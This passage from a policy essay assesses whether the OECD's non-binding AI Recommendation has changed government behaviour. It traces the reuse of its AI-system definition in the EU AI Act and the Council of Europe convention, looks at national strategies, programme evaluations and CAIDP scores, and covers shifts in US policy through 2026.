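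Defenders can reply that a binding form would not have helped this applicant much. An OECD Decision does not give individuals access to a court, so the remedy would have to come from national law in any case. This reply holds if the alternative is a Decision, but it is weak if the alternative is a treaty that obliges its parties to create remedies, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. The objection therefore defeats the argument that the Recommendation can substitute for such a treaty, but governments can adopt both.

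### Promises that cost nothing

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with their agreements because they promised only what they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from states' compliance with most agreements that enforcement matters little. They called an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise have done. The fact that states comply with shallow agreements without enforcement is not evidence of how they would behave under deep ones.

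The American case fits this argument well. Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, and in May Kratsios told his OECD audience that its policies "should sound familiar" because the Recommendation addressed so many of the same issues. VentureBeat reported at the time of the vote that roughly 30 countries already had a national AI policy. Five years later, the committee counted 41 adherents with AI strategies, which must include many that would have had one without the Recommendation.

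This is not really an objection to soft law, since Downs and his colleagues were writing about treaties, and a binding Decision with the same wording as paragraph 2.3(b) would have been just as shallow. Shallow agreements can also be useful. A common definition saves work, and a government that wants to drop a policy may hesitate if it has to explain itself to its peers. The point about peers is only a prediction, and counting strategies cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require cases in which a government did something it had not already planned to do.

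### Whether soft law is a category at all

In *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996), Klabbers argues that law can be more or less precise or far-reaching, but not more or less binding. Courts faced with a supposedly soft instrument end up treating it either as law or as something else, so the category in between is unnecessary. On this view, the AI Recommendation is a political instrument rather than a legal one.

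Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, keep the category of soft law and treat hard and soft instruments as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. The Recommendation would be an antagonist if the OECD official is right that the United States joined partly to check European rule-making, because Washington would then have been using a non-binding text to compete with binding ones.

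Klabbers could accept this and still call it politics, but the label would not change an adherent's legal position. His argument is most useful as a warning against taking "soft law" to mean a weak legal duty.

### The same choice again

The OECD has continued to use this form for new technologies. Ministers welcomed a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies in June 2026 (OECD, 2026). A year earlier, the OECD had listed a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in the Labour Market among the instruments in development, but the OECD Council does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. If it does, governments will have chosen a non-binding text for a field in which the Council of Europe paper criticises the lack of remedies.

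The United Kingdom is also putting international principles first. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and said he wanted agreement on it during the presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that he placed such principles ahead of a dedicated British AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

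- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement leaves the compact's legal form open. The G20 has no founding treaty and no power to bind its members, so a political text is the most likely outcome unless governments negotiate a separate treaty. The arguments for a political text would be much the same as in 2019. Burnham sees an approaching "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, which makes speed more important. The G20 also includes China and India, neither of which is a named adherent to the OECD text.

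The British government is legislating where it already knows what rule it wants. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would raise fines for firms that don't comply. The compact so far sets no such deadline for AI developers and uses only the word "quick".

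## Whether the Recommendation has changed what governments do

Defenders of the Recommendation point to binding laws that reuse its wording and to national AI strategies published since 2019. Sceptics answer that governments would have passed laws and written strategies anyway. Much of the evidence on both sides is similarity between documents, so the order in which they were written matters.

### The definition in binding law

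The clearest case of reuse is the definition of an AI system, which appears in two binding instruments of 2024. One is the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, and the other is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can also join. In its 2024 report, the OECD says that both adopted its updated definition. Article 3(1) of the Act, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, and Article 2 of the convention largely support this.

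| Element | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Convention, Article 2 | Earlier official text with this wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "machine-based system" | same | same | OECD, 2019 |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | same | same | European Parliament, June 2023 |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same | same | "infers": Council of the EU, December 2022 |
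| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | same | same | "content": European Commission, 2021; the rest: OECD, 2019 |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | same | "may influence" | "physical": European Parliament, June 2023 |
| Autonomy | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | as OECD | AI Act wording: OECD, 2019 |
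| Adaptiveness | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD | none |

The convention changes one verb, while the AI Act makes a larger change by moving autonomy into the definition itself. The OECD text notes in a separate sentence that systems differ in autonomy, but under the Act a system must operate with some autonomy to be covered. The Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A script that sorts job applications by a fixed formula would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

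The order of drafting suggests that the OECD had less influence on the Act than the final wording implies. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it borrowed "human-defined objectives" from the 2019 Recommendation but added "content" to the list of outputs, more than two years before the OECD did. In December 2022 the EU's member states agreed their own version in the Council of the EU, a different body from the OECD Council. That version covered systems with "elements of autonomy" that infer how to achieve their objectives, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022).

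The European Parliament approved its amendments on 14 June 2023, as its *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023) records. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) describes the new definition as aligned with the OECD's, but the passage it quotes already contains "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", which the OECD adopted only in November. The OECD gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical".

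Even so, EU legislators may not have invented these phrases. Officials were discussing the OECD revision in the same year, and many governments involved belonged to both organisations, so either body could have borrowed from the other's drafts. Even "infers" has an OECD precedent, since the expert group of 2018-19 had described AI systems as using "model inference to formulate options". Overlapping groups of officials probably worked out the two definitions together. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that by November 2023 observers expected the AI Act to adopt the OECD's version. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act a month later.

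The OECD text still affected binding law. In December 2022, EU governments agreed on a different definition of an AI system for the AI Act, but they later replaced it with one that matches the OECD's almost word for word. However, the definition only determines which systems the Act covers. The Act's prohibited practices, conformity assessments and fines have no counterpart in the Recommendation, and the Commission proposed the Act before the OECD revised the Recommendation. Reuse of the definition is therefore good evidence that the OECD helped governments use the same terms, but not that it led them to regulate.

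The convention's legal force was still in doubt in 2026. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, counted 45 countries that had "signed or ratified" it by May, a figure that combines signatures and ratifications, and asked whether enough would ratify. Yoder and Randolph (2025), in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, wrote that it "went into force", apparently by mistake. Uruguay joined the convention in September 2025, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which Rotenberg founded. The convention could therefore come to bind Uruguay to the OECD's definition, although Uruguay is not a named adherent to the Recommendation.

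### Strategies before and after May 2019

The OECD counts 41 adherents with national AI strategies, but several of those strategies came before the Recommendation. Canada launched its strategy in 2017, France in March 2018 and Germany in November 2018. The OECD also names Lithuania, with Italy, Korea and Türkiye, among the adherents whose strategies draw on the OECD AI Principles, but Lithuania published its strategy in April 2019, a month before the Council adopted them. Lithuanian officials may have worked from the drafts, or the OECD may have had later Lithuanian policy in mind.

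Governments that never adhered have published AI strategies too. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed 40 countries in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* and found that all had published one. The sample includes China, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a named adherent, so having a strategy is not a sign of adherence. The researchers work at Beijing institutes and had Chinese state funding, but it is easy to check whether a government has published a strategy. They chose the 40 countries, so the result does not mean that every country has one.

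The Recommendation may have indirectly influenced the later policies of China, India and South Africa, which welcomed the G20 AI Principles in 2019. That influence cannot explain China's national plan, published in July 2017, or the strategy of the United Arab Emirates, which dates from the same year. The United Arab Emirates is also not a G20 member.

References in the policies themselves are better evidence of the Recommendation's influence than the number of strategies. The OECD reports that Japan cited the principles in major government initiatives, including discussions at its AI Strategy Council, and that the cross-sectoral principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect them. The UK's 2023 principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision, all of which appear in the Recommendation's principles 1.2 to 1.5. In the United States,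 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems in its guidance on managing AI risk. That framework came after the Recommendation and is not part of it, but is based on its definitions.

These examples show that officials read the OECD's work and found it useful, but not what they would have written without it. Fairness, transparency and safety were common themes in AI ethics by 2019, so a British civil servant could have found them in many other sources.

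CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) makes the much stronger claim that, among hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only the OECD and G20 principles "have significantly shaped the policies and practices of national governments". Its scoring does not support that claim. On the metric for implementing the principles, it gave top marks to Canada, France, Japan and Korea, which it described as the countries "central to the development and implementation" of the framework. A government that helped write the principles would naturally have policies that resemble them, as the American case in 2019 already suggested, and in such cases the influence may have run from national policy to the OECD.

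To tell whether the Recommendation influenced national strategies or merely resembles them, a researcher would have to compare strategies written before and after May 2019, and adherents with similar countries that stayed out. If adherents' texts moved towards the OECD's wording and the others did not, the defenders would have a strong case. The OECD's mapping only matches adherents' strategies to the ten provisions. These are so broad that a strategy with chapters on research and skills will match several of them even if the Recommendation had no influence on it.

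The Recommendation's preamble calls for a "well-informed whole-of-society public debate", so how governments wrote their strategies also matters. In *Missing Persons*, a qualitative study, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined whether 68 countries and the European Union consulted their citizens on these documents and responded to the comments. They concluded that policymakers were missing an opportunity to build trust by not involving a broader range of people. Many governments had thus adopted the OECD's subject matter without much of the public debate it favours.

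### Announced programmes and evaluated ones

Governments that publish a strategy may not carry it out or check whether it worked. Aaronson (2023) tested this on OECD data in *Building Trust in AI*, a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI. She and a research assistant classified every initiative in the OECD.AI database as of 25 August 2022, when 61 countries and the EU were reporting to it, and compared the entries with national sources. The database listed 814 initiatives, or 780 excluding four duplicates and about 30 blank entries.

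Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these. When Aaronson followed up the claims, she found:

- four actual evaluations
- three evaluations in progress, with no methodology given
- 27 entries with no link to an evaluation
- eight reports that described a programme without assessing whether it had met its objectives
- five links that led to an error page or to a government site without the evaluation
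- one Japanese document that she could not translate adequately.

She found that governments had evaluated four of 814 programmes, or 0.49%. She judged those four evaluations useful and credible but not fully independent. The OECD's site also listed activities, such as public consultations, for which she could find no evidence elsewhere.

OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They said they encouraged governments to evaluate their work and to think about the data this would require. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had begun decades earlier. Staff also explained that national contact points may lack complete information from the many agencies working on AI, and that some report far more than others. The database does have gaps. Aaronson notes, for example, that only Chile had entered its participation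 in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement that also includes New Zealand and Singapore.

This reply makes the 0.49% figure less convincing, because a government may have carried out an evaluation without providing a link. It does less to explain why governments claimed to have evaluated only 48 of 780 initiatives, or about 6%, because a contact point who knew of an evaluation had every reason to mention it. The argument about timing is also weaker now, since the OECD still found in its 2024 report that evaluation of national strategies was rare.

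The low rate of evaluation counts slightly against the adherents by the Recommendation's own standard. Under paragraph 2.5(d), governments should "gather the evidence base to assess progress" in implementing the principles. The paragraph does not call for an evaluation of every grant or training scheme, and Aaronson's sample includes governments outside the Recommendation. But a government with hardly any evaluations has little evidence to gather. Even a full set of evaluations would not settle the dispute between defenders and sceptics, because an evaluation can show that a skills programme worked without showing that the OECD had anything to do with it.

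### Outside scores

CAIDP has scored countries every year since 2021. Its 2026 edition covers 90 countries, up from 80 in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). Researchers use legal texts and other official documents to score each country on 12 metrics, then sort the countries into five tiers. According to Rotenberg, the top tier consists of Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany are in the second tier, the United States has dropped to the third, and China, India and Russia are in the fourth.

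Only two of the 12 metrics concern the Recommendation: whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it has implemented them. Others cover the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, public participation, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and endorsement of the Council of Europe convention, for which CAIDP campaigned. In the 2022 edition, the score for implementing the Universal Declaration followed the ratings of Freedom House, an American group that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. A country's tier therefore reflects its general political freedom and its treaty record as well as its AI policy.

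The scores also depend on judgement. On one slide, Rotenberg lists Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, "in progress", among that country's strengths, but he notes on another that the bill failed to pass Parliament. Zeng and colleagues rank China first and the United States second, nearly the opposite result for the two largest AI powers, because their index scores research and industry as well as regulation. Neither ranking can show whether the Recommendation works.

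CAIDP's staff are cautious about what governments have done. Yoder and Randolph see a "near-global consensus" on ideas such as transparency and fairness, but consider the pace of implementation and enforcement the main remaining challenge. Their caution is telling because CAIDP treats the OECD AI Principles as a benchmark and would presumably be glad to report that they had succeeded.

### American policy from 2019 to 2026

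The United States is the hardest case for the Recommendation's defenders, because it helped shape the Recommendation and has since moved away from much of the policy associated with it. In December 2020, President Trump signed an executive order promoting trustworthy AI in the federal government. President Biden issued a wider order on AI safety in 2023, and his administration signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. He then issued "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI", an order intended to increase American dominance in AI, promote innovation and remove regulatory barriers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

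Rotenberg adds that the administration withdrew from 66 international organisations, including important AI governance bodies, ended AI safety research programmes at federal agencies and stopped engaging with the convention. He says the administration replaced a framework of democratic values with an agenda of "AI dominance" and deregulation. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, also describes the White House turning from international collaboration on safety to deregulation and dominance.

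Rotenberg's conclusion that the administration has "effectively abandoned its commitments" under both the OECD AI Principles and the convention is too strong for the Recommendation, at least on regulation. The Recommendation does not recommend robust regulation. Paragraph 2.3(b) is worded so loosely that an administration that reviews its predecessor's rules and repeals them to encourage innovation can plausibly claim to have followed it. Paragraph 2.3(a) favours an "agile policy environment" and "outcome-based approaches that provide flexibility". Washington can also point to paragraph 2.1, on investment. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025.

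The EU can also rely on paragraph 2.3. It reviewed its framework, decided that it needed a new law, and included a chapter of measures to support innovation in the AI Act. Critics may doubt that the Act encourages innovation or that the American order produces trustworthy AI, but paragraph 2.3 offers no way to settle these disputes. Both governments can claim to follow the paragraph, and it has not constrained either of them on the question that divides them most.

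Other parts of the Recommendation are harder to reconcile with American policy. Under paragraph 2.5(a), governments should "actively co-operate to advance these principles", without the qualifier "as appropriate". Leaving international AI bodies is hardly consistent with that provision, although the United States remains a member of the OECD.

The sharpest conflict concerns misinformation. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, which the OECD had cited as a sign of its influence. Since May 2024, principle 1.2 has included "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", and principle 1.1 names environmental sustainability and the reduction of inequalities. Adherents are supposed to promote these principles, and a government that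 deletes these subjects from its national guidance is hardly doing so. The administration could cite principle 1.2's protection of freedom of expression, but that protection is a reason to address misinformation carefully rather than to omit it.

The public record shows no penalty from the OECD for any of this. The United States keeps its seat on the Council and, under the consensus rule, could block the next revision of the text. The most visible consequence is the downgrade by CAIDP, a private organisation. Even the downgrade may understate the change in federal policy, since Whitford suggests that the country's middling position in a prominent annual index may be partly due to laws passed by individual states. Rotenberg believes that allies now doubt American reliability on AI governance, which would be a real harm, but he does not measure it.

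A binding instrument would not necessarily have made departure harder. The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, so the new administration could disengage without breaking the treaty's substantive rules. The American experience also does not apply equally to every adherent. A candidate for OECD membership that removed misinformation from its national guidance would have to explain the change to the committees reviewing its application, and any OECD member, including the United States, could hold up its entry.
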